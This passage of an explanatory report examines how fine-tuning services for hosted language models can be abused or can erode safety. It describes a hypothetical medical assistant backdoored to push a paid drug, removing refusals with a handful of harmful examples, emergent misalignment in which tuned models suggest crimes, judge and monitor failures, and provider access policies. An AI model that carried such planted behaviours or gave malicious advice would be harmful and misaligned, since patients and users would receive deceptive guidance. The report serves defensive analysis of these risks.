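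A provider could go further by rounding the values or reporting them only once per epoch, but then an honest customer would learn later that a job is going wrong. Labunets and colleagues doubt that limits on settings can solve the problem in general, because the best learning rate depends on the size of the dataset and low rates often make training more stable. OpenAI began enforcing a minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers did not know why.

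### What separation between customers protects

Each fine-tuning job trains its own adapter, so one customer cannot damage another's model. Contracts also protect customers' data. Microsoft promises that a customer's training data, prompts and responses are not available to other customers, and that it will not use them to train foundation models without permission. The washing-machine firm therefore need not worry that a competitor will read its training file or get a better model from its examples.

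However, all the tuned models descend from the same base model. If one customer recovers a passage from it or learns how to fool it, the discovery may apply to every application built on that model. Customers also share the provider's machines. A large number of jobs from one account can lengthen the queue for everyone else, and a software fault that applied the wrong adapter would give one firm's users another firm's model. A scandal about one chatbot can make buyers wary of others that run on the same company's models, even if their developers were careful.

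Separation can also make abuse harder to spot. Under Microsoft's promise, OpenAI has no access to the training data, prompts or responses of customers who tune its models on Microsoft's service. If OpenAI catches one kind of malicious training file on its own platform, it can't search the files of Microsoft's customers for similar ones and has to rely on Microsoft's checks.

### The cost to honest customers

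Attacks also harm customers who did nothing wrong. False alarms block some customers' fine-tuning jobs, and many more customers end up with a stricter service. Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024 and never used their prompt injections against real targets. Even so, from April 2025 every developer who used the Gemini fine-tuning interface lost access to the lowest learning rates and the smallest batch sizes.

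Other defenses also burden customers in general. Identity checks add paperwork, tests before release add delays, and the provider will probably raise its prices to cover the expense. A small charity may give up as a result, which also harms the people it would have served, although nobody will count them as victims of an attack. A provider should weigh these losses against the harm it expects to prevent, especially before restricting all customers to stop a few.

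### A medical assistant with a planted behavior

Suppose a firm sells clinics an assistant that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatment. The assistant runs on a closed model that the firm has fine-tuned through the provider's API. Most of the training answers are sound. But when the notes mention a certain combination of conditions, the answers recommend a drug whose maker secretly pays the firm, always with a fluent medical reason.

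Yang, Jin and colleagues showed in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) that a hosted model can learn this sort of behavior. They used Microsoft's service to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4 on summaries of 1,000 hospital notes, once with sound answers and once with altered ones, and tested the tuned models on 200 other notes. The table shows how often the tuned models made three of the recommendations.

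| Recommendation | GPT-4o, sound answers | GPT-4o, altered answers | GPT-4, sound answers | GPT-4, altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 21.9% | 85.1% |

On three standard sets of medical questions, the GPT-4o versions trained on altered answers scored within four percentage points of those trained on sound answers in eight of nine comparisons, and 6.5 points lower in the ninth. A clinic that checked only such scores before buying the assistant would probably miss the problem. However, Yang and colleagues altered the answers for patients in general, so testing their models on a few ordinary notes would have revealed it. The hypothetical firm's assistant would be harder to catch because it gives bad answers only for some patients.

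Those patients suffer the most direct harm. Yang and colleagues found altered outputs that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of medical applications, adds that a tampered model could underestimate how severe a disease is in particular groups. Doctors who follow bad advice may get the blame. Makers of better drugs lose sales, and firms with honest medical assistants lose their customers' trust.

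A patient sees one recommendation with a plausible reason. The doctor may catch a plainly dangerous drug, but probably not one that is merely a worse choice than another. An automated check may do no better. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell altered answers from sound ones, it was right less than 1% of the time. Guessing would do far better, so GPT-4 apparently classified almost all of the altered answers as sound.

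Access to the model's internals may help detect manipulation. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes tests in which hidden instructions, rather than fine-tuning, steered a medical model toward a particular drug. In one test, a judge given only the answers flagged 12 of 50 cases, while monitoring that put the model's internal state into words flagged 39. If the model is closed, the provider can monitor its internals but the clinic cannot.

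A pharmacist might notice that prescriptions for one drug have risen, which would be a reason to ask questions but hardly proof of tampering, because medical advice differs widely even between unaltered models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of patients for whom unaltered models recommended the vaccine ranged from 8% to 100%. The provider can make a fairer comparison by giving the same notes to the base model and the tuned one, then reading the training answers for similar cases. It can also reword the notes and see whether the advice changes. Rewording cut the attack's success rate on the tuned GPT-4o by about 43 percentage points on average, although a customer who expects this check can prepare for it.

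Doctors can overrule the assistant, and a clinic can stop using it, but that protects only their own patients. Only the firm and the provider can stop it everywhere, and the firm does not want to. The provider can refuse the fine-tuning job, hold back the tuned model or disable it later. It is harder to warn patients who have already received bad advice. The provider knows which account sent each request, but the clinics know who the patients are, and the provider may have to ask the firm that planted the behavior for the clinics' names.

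## How much safety behavior fine-tuning removes

Teaching a model to recommend the wrong drug requires a training file written for that purpose, but removing its refusals can take far less effort, and some customers do it by accident. Estimates of how many refusals fine-tuning removes range from none to nearly all, partly because models and training data differ and partly because researchers measure different things.

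### How researchers measure the loss

The usual test puts the same harmful requests to a model before and after training and compares how often it complies:

harmful response rate = harmful requests the model complied with ÷ harmful requests it received

Several of the studies below use HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compiled it from the uses that OpenAI and Meta forbid, with 30 requests in each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. If a model complies with 6 requests before fine-tuning and 293 afterwards, its compliance rate has risen from 1.8% to 88.8%.

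Reading every answer by hand would take too long, so researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate each answer from 1 to 5. Only answers rated 5 counted toward their harmfulness rate. Other researchers count every answer that a judge labels unsafe, and some count every answer without a stock refusal phrase, even if it is gibberish. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same behavior.

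Judges recognize refusals well, but many can't distinguish a useful harmful answer from one that agrees to help and then provides nothing. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compared such judges and found that one gave empty agreement its top harm score every time. Another averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these answers, despite instructions to treat them as harmless.

A harmful response rate should also be reported with a capability test, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer write a working program is of little use to an attacker. Many researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A good score indicates that the model has kept its general knowledge, though its harmful answers may still be wrong.

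Researchers can check separately whether the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, ran the answers through GPT-2, a small older model, and computed their perplexity. For an answer of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The value is high when GPT-2 assigns the words low probabilities, as it does with garbled text. This check exposed a serious error by the judge. Some models had learned to answer school science questions with a single letter and then answered harmful requests the same way, and the judge marked many of those letters unsafe. On Qwen-4B, a small open-weight model, the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49% after training on the science questions, but the judge's mistakes probably explain much of the rise.

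The choice of test questions can reverse a result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on math problems, it looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Results also vary by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on the same data five times and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. After four epochs, the harmful response rate was 73% in one run and 82% in another. A provider that compares two defenses using one run of each may mistake chance variation for a real difference. Any fixed list of requests can also miss behavior that depends on context, as with the GPT-4o variants in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that looked fine on standard questions but misbehaved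 when the prompt resembled a coding task.

### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

Shortly after OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 10 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The job cost less than $0.20 and produced the jump from 1.8% to 88.8% in the example above. With 100 examples, the rate was only slightly higher, at 91.8%. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, was a little more resistant. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with 10 examples and to 80% with 100.

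OpenAI's checks did not stop these jobs. Researchers have since removed refusals from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as well (Fraser et al.; Egler et al.).

The 2023 study also covered customers who mean no harm. Qi and colleagues trained the same two models for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and on Dolly, a similar collection from Databricks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system message. Llama-2's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

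After fine-tuning, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests in other categories. In further tests on Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally removed more safety behavior, but extra epochs did not always do so. Qi and colleagues suspected that a model trained for too long gets worse at answering anything, including harmful requests.

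These results changed how researchers thought about fine-tuning services, but they describe a model and a set of checks from 2023.

### Harmless data on newer open-weight models

More recent open-weight models can lose their refusals just as easily, depending on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, once by retraining all the weights and once with a low-rank adapter. They tested each model on HEx-PHI and MMLU.

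| Training on Alpaca | Llama, harmful response rate | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, harmful response rate | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

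The model that complies with the most harmful requests is not necessarily the most dangerous, because fine-tuning can also damage its capabilities. After full retraining on 5,000 examples, Llama complied with most harmful requests but scored 28% on an exam where guessing earns 25%, so an attacker would get little from it. The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is a bigger concern. With it, the model complied with almost half the harmful requests but lost only about three points on the exam, and many hosted services use adapters. Qwen barely changed under the same treatment, so a provider has to measure its own model rather than rely on results from another.

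The type of data matters at least as much as the amount. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, depending on the random seed. Training on Dolly or a collection of programming exercises had similar effects. But the rate was 0.3% with every seed after training on grade-school math problems, and 1.4% after training on a set of medical exam questions. Two judges scored the responses, and their results agreed to within three percentage points throughout.

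Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that training on tasks whose answers a program can check did little damage to safety. They trained adapters on math, science and reading questions and tested the most accurate version of each model, which a customer would probably use. Llama-8B started at 5.1% and ended between 3.6% and 7.8%. Qwen-4B became considerably safer after the math training, going from 27% to 8.5%. In general, safety was worst after the first epoch or two and then recovered, so a customer who picks an early checkpoint may get a less safe model than the final one.

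A provider can't assume that math and science are safe subjects for fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that math problems, sentiment labeling and code weakened the safety behavior of two older models, Llama-2 and Mistral. The washing-machine firm's file of free-form, helpful answers also looks more like Alpaca than like a set of math problems.

### Harmless data on newer hosted models

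The evidence about hosted models is much more limited but more encouraging. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini on the same Alpaca and Dolly examples that had made their open-weight models substantially more harmful. On average, the tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. According to OpenAI's log, each new model went through a safety evaluation before release. Fraser and colleagues inferred that OpenAI was doing something to preserve safety, but they could not tell whether it did so during training or when the model answered requests.

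Some answers got worse despite the lower rate. The model tuned on Dolly produced a death threat and a crude sexual insult, while the original model produced nothing similar. A provider that tracks only how often a model refuses would record the tuned model as an improvement.

OpenAI researchers reported a milder version of the problem in a larger model, GPT-4o. In Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the model became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after only 5 to 10 updates on harmless text written by people. "Misaligned" here means showing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. The large accidental losses seen on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 may therefore no longer occur on OpenAI's service, but it would be unsafe to assume the same of a provider that has not published measurements.

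### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model respond harmfully to harmless requests. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

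*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found worse behavior on all six of its tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, failures on a test of truthfulness by 19.5, and misaligned answers on a more general test by 13.4.

To rule out code training in general as the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write both secure and insecure answers to the same programming requests. They also had it write correct and incorrect advice in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per area. Some of the incorrect answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and others contained subtler errors. They then tested each tuned model on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

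The models trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every area, while those trained on correct answers did not. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than the absurd ones. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting.

An honest customer's training file could also contain wrong answers, for example if a software firm uploads its old code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. A firm whose code contains only a small share of bad examples is therefore unlikely to produce a misaligned model this way. The researchers warn, though, that earlier poisoning studies changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of bad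 data.

The effect also appears in reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It also became misaligned, although the researchers never showed it wrong answers to imitate. The purpose of such a job is visible only in the grader.

Results are less uniform on open-weight models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, and counted the effect as consistent only if it appeared with both random seeds. It also cites earlier work that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

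### The personas behind it

To find out why fine-tuning on bad car advice might lead a model to suggest bank robbery, OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder to break these activations down into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of content.

First they gave the original and the tuned models the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They took 1,000 features with large increases and tested whether each one affects behavior, using a method called steering. If h is the model's internal state at some layer and d is the direction that belongs to a feature, steering replaces h with

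h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Strengthening ten of the features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the tuned models behave better.

The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes bad advice more probable. That character would also have opinions about money, power and human beings, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. This explanation fits some of o3-mini's written reasoning, which mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

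Activity in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment at that level. Only the provider can measure this activity on a hosted model.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that restoring certain of them brings back good behavior. But weakening many of the features that did this best in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Losing a helpful character may therefore contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it.

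Evidence for the persona account extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. By strengthening individual features, they got previously well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

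### Why refusals are easy to lose

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning removes ordinary refusals. Testing them usually requires access to a model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models with eight billion parameters or fewer. It is not yet known whether the explanations hold for the much larger models that providers sell.

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the version of Llama-2 without safety training to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model that has begun to apologize will usually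 go on to refuse, because text on the internet that starts this way usually does too.

They also compared the two versions' predictions word by word along a set of harmful answers. At each position k, they computed

Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v as the next one, and q(v) is the probability from the untrained version. Dₖ is zero if the predictions are identical. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had left the rest of the answer almost as it was. When the researchers fine-tuned the safe model on harmful examples, the early tokens also changed most, and the harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

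Changes to a model's opening words don't fully explain the loss of safety, because restoring those words doesn't always restore safety. Guo and colleagues tested this on two Llama models that had received extra safety training and then lost its effect when fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. Starting every answer with a refusal phrase cut one model's rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, but the other's only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

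A second explanation is forgetting. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and a fine-tuning file normally contains no examples of refusal to help the model retain that behavior. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related idea called elasticity, in which further training tends to pull the model back toward its behavior before safety training because pre-training used so much more data.

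Fraser and colleagues tested the forgetting account, in which new material displaces old habits, by having a small Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then training it on those answers. The questions and the procedure stayed the same, but the answers contained little that was new to the model. It lost far less of its safety behavior than it did with the original answers. The loss therefore depends more on the content of the answers than on training itself, as expected if the forgetting account is right.

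However, the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that a simple classifier reading Llama's internal state at the end of a request could still separate the two almost perfectly, even in models that now complied with half of the harmful ones. The difference in internal state shrank only at the last position before the answer, to about 30% of its original size in the weakened models.

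Guo and colleagues located the failure in a similar place. They compared the scores that the model gives to refusal words and compliance words as candidates for the first word of its answer:

margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

A positive margin means the model tends to refuse. In the tuned Llama model, the refusal score still rose as the request passed through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the tuned one recovered 96.9% of the lost margin. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals also brought the rate back to 0%. This suggests the model had kept its ability to refuse, since relearning it would probably take more than ten examples.

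This points to a third explanation, a general shift toward compliance. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a training file answers questions a model tends to refuse, the model learns to answer instead of refusing, whether or not the questions are dangerous. This carries over to harmful requests only if the model has to change a lot and no narrow rule fits the training file. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% of the questions in one harmless training set and 94% in another. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the first set and 5% after training on the second, which a narrow rule could fit.

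This account should worry providers with customers in medicine or computer security. Those customers often fine-tune a model because it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, so their files may contain many examples of the kind that Wang, Hu and colleagues describe. But the account can't fully explain the Alpaca results, since a safety-trained model already answers most everyday instructions.

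The three explanations overlap. A shift toward compliance would show up first in the opening words of an answer, and could reasonably be described as forgetting to refuse. The persona account concerns a different change. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice, a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version. Losing refusals cannot have caused the change in that version, because it had none to lose. A tuned model may therefore refuse every request on a standard list and still volunteer malicious advice to someone who asks how to earn some money, so a provider has to test for both problems.

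## Deciding who may fine-tune which models

Before a provider reads a training file or tests a tuned model, it has already decided who may submit jobs and which base models they may train. These access rules matter because the later checks will miss some malicious jobs. Suppose a service runs N jobs a year, a share m of them is malicious, and the later checks have a detection rate of d (the share of malicious jobs they flag). Then

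malicious models released = N × m × (1 − d)

With 100,000 jobs a year, one in every 10,000 of them malicious, and a detection rate of 90%, one malicious model gets through each year. Strict admission lowers m, the malicious share of jobs, and closing the service brings N, the number of jobs, to zero. Offering only weaker models doesn't change how many malicious models get through, but it limits what each can do. The formula probably overstates the benefit of admission checks, because the malicious customers who pass them are likely to be more skilled and so better at evading later checks.

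### Older and smaller models

A provider can keep its strongest models out of the fine-tuning service. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compared eight AI companies. Anthropic's leading model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, but the models it offered for fine-tuning were three sizes of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Google was less cautious and let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in the comparison.

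A model without refusals can only help with what its base model can do. If anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, a malicious customer gains little by tuning an old closed one. Limiting customers to old models therefore works well against those who want help with weapons or malware. It does much less against a firm that wants to slant product recommendations, since an old model can do that too. Old models can also pose privacy risks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was old and small by 2025 but had still memorized private e-mail addresses. Older models may also have weaker safety training.

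This policy gives honest customers lower-quality models and takes more of their time. Providers retire their older models first, and a tuned model normally becomes unavailable when the provider retires its base, so a firm that tunes an old model will soon have to repeat the tuning on a newer one.

### Whom to admit

Ordinary fine-tuning at Microsoft starts with an account on Azure, its cloud platform, which a customer can create for free. A provider that wants to know more about its customers can verify their identity, ask what the tuned model is for, require a record of past spending, or have staff vet each applicant.

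Verifying identity makes abuse riskier for customers, who can no longer expect to stay anonymous, and makes it harder for banned customers to return under another name, but it does not reveal what a customer intends. Asking customers for their purpose gives a reviewer something to compare with the training file, even though customers can easily lie. If a firm says it wants to answer warranty questions and then uploads chemistry lessons, the provider has a reason to look closer.

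Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20, so the price of a training job deters almost nobody. Requiring a spending history before fine-tuning raises that price and gives the provider months of ordinary use to review. OpenAI already sorts its API customers by spending for other purposes. According to its *Changelog*, organizations move up automatically through three usage tiers as their total purchases grow. However, a well-funded attacker can spend the money or take over an account that has already spent it, while a small charity may never reach the threshold.

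Manual vetting can catch more, but the staff time it takes depends heavily on whether reviewers vet jobs or customers. OpenAI opened self-service fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. If there were 200,000 jobs and each took half an hour to review, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 80 people working full time for those eight months. Spending two hours on each of 5,000 organizations would take 10,000 hours, or about eight people over the same period. A provider can therefore vet each customer once, but it will need automated checks for most jobs. Vetting a company also reveals little about the individual employees who can log in to its account.

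Providers already vet customers for access to some sensitive models. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organizations and to internal research by authorized users. Its Daybreak program for computer security has two levels. At the lower level, approved defenders use general-purpose models for work such as code review. The higher level requires separate approval and covers models trained specifically for tasks like penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). These programs govern the use of finished models rather than fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning service could have the same two levels.

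Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to its customers generally but limits it for GPT-5 to invited customers, and it tells those interested to contact their Microsoft account team. The restriction may have as much to do with scarce processors or sales strategy as with security. It favors large companies, which have an account team to call. A university laboratory or a two-person startup might be just as trustworthy but never get an invitation.

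### Limits on jobs, and terms of use

A provider can also admit nearly everyone and restrict what they may do. A cap on the size of training files would interfere with large honest jobs but do little to stop customers from removing refusals, which took only ten examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A high minimum wouldn't help either, since a customer can pad a file with harmless examples. Limits on hyperparameters help somewhat more. Google's limits made its loss reports less useful to attackers, and a cap on the learning rate could also preserve some safety behavior, judging by Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2. A cap on the number of jobs would hinder attacks that need many of them, such as Labunets and colleagues' prompt injections, which took about 90 jobs each.

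Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from surprise bills, but a provider could also use such a pause to review an unusually large job before it continues.

Contract terms define abuse in advance, which makes it easier for the provider to close an account or go to court. Honest customers can also see which uses the provider won't accept and avoid them. But the terms cannot stop a training job. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's own models, bans malicious code, scams, unlicensed medical advice and automated decisions about people's jobs or insurance, among other things. It also makes customers responsible for what others do with the products they build.

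The policy forbids removing a model's safeguards to produce banned content, so whether a customer breaks it depends on their purpose. A researcher who removes refusals to study a defense may be within the rules, while someone who wants malware is not, even if they upload identical files. Such terms are also hard to enforce against a customer whose real name the provider doesn't know, so they work best with identity checks.

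The strictest option short of refusing everybody is to end self-service and have the provider's staff handle each project. In 2024 OpenAI offered customers expert help with building custom models, alongside its public interface. Staff who prepare the data with a customer learn far more about the customer's aims than a reviewer who sees only a file. But few customers can afford this service, and it would have been far more than the washing-machine firm needed for its warranty questions.

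### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI was for several years the main place where outsiders could fine-tune a well-known closed model. It is now ending self-service fine-tuning in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start a job |
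| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| December 15, 2026 | Remaining customers can no longer start jobs (originally January 6, 2027) |
| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI retires the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every model tuned from them |

OpenAI originally told active customers that they could start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. It has since moved the cutoff to December 15, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the October shutdowns.

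OpenAI promised that existing tuned models would keep running until it retired their base models, but a customer who starts a job on the last permitted day will have a model that works for only about a month. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the notice included no reason, so the shorter period is poor evidence of a safety problem.

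OpenAI attributed its decision to end self-serve fine-tuning to demand and cost. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes its e-mail to developers, in which OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Customers on its developer forum guessed at other reasons. One, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of processors. The closure also removes a route for malicious customers, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

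The steps taken in May and July based eligibility on past use. After May 7, no newcomer could qualify, however honest, but a malicious customer who had run a job before that date and kept using the resulting model could continue.

### What customers can still tune

Closing OpenAI's own platform does not stop people from fine-tuning its models, because Microsoft runs a separate service. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), posted by a Microsoft employee in February 2026, gives that service's schedule. Customers who were already tuning GPT-4o there by March 31, 2026 could continue until at least the end of September. Their tuned models will run until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI switches off its own. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Microsoft planned to accept training jobs until it retires the base models and to host the tuned versions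 for another year.

A malicious customer whom OpenAI turned away in May could open an Azure account and fine-tune GPT-4.1 there, which weakens any security benefit of OpenAI's decision. When two companies host the same model, the one with the looser rules largely determines who can fine-tune it.

| Service | Models | Who can start a job | Information from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Existing active customers, until December 15 | December 2026 |
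| Microsoft, supervised | GPT-4.1 family | Azure customers | February 2026 |
| Microsoft, supervised | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Existing customers, until at least the end of September 2026 | February 2026 |
| Microsoft, reinforcement | o4-mini | Azure customers | May 2026 |
| Microsoft, reinforcement | GPT-5 | Invited customers | May 2026 |
| Google, through its Vertex AI cloud service | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Business customers | Models: November 2025; service still open: May 2026 |
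| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Business customers | Models: November 2025; service still open: May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | Open-weight models, including its own Inkling | Customers who accept its terms | July to October 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's comparison is therefore out of date on OpenAI, which offered fine-tuning a year ago, as Google and Anthropic did, but is now leaving the business. Sawers reported in May that Google and Anthropic still offered it, though the models available may have changed since the institute listed them. The institute also noted that both companies had safety mitigations for fine-tuning, but this doesn't show how many malicious jobs those mitigations catch.

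### Tinker, and models whose weights are public

Access rules have less effect on Tinker, where customers write their own training loops, because the weights are public. When Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, it published the full weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and let customers fine-tune the model on Tinker (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*). A customer the company refuses can download Inkling and train it on rented processors.

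Someone who downloads Inkling agrees to the same acceptable use policy as a Tinker customer, but Thinking Machines Lab can't see what they do with the model. On Tinker, the company runs the computation, so it can at least examine a job and close the account. A very strict admission rule could therefore backfire by pushing suspicious customers to fine-tune on machines the company can't monitor.

Training one of Tinker's largest models without a fine-tuning service takes expensive hardware and people who know how to use it. Refusing a customer therefore still stops an attacker who lacks either, though not a well-funded one.

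### Whether to close the service

Closing a fine-tuning service stops every malicious job on it, including those that later checks would miss, such as training sets whose examples look harmless individually. If a provider's best model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, ensuring that nobody can use the service to remove the model's refusals may be worth more than the income from honest customers.

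Most restrictions offer no such certainty, and their value depends on the checks that follow. Suppose that the service with 100,000 jobs adds an identity check that keeps out half of the malicious jobs and a tenth of the honest ones. It then turns away about 10,000 honest jobs a year. If the later checks catch 90% of malicious jobs, the identity check prevents one malicious release every two years; if they catch only 50%, it prevents five. Preventing those releases may justify turning away so many honest jobs if the model could help kill people, but not if it could at worst write slanted shopping advice. The case for strict admission is therefore much stronger for a provider's best models than for its old ones.

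Some customers excluded from fine-tuning can follow OpenAI's advice and write better prompts instead, which leaves the base model's safety behavior unchanged. Exclusion hurts customers more when prompting can't replace fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and retrieved documents could not produce a consistent personality.

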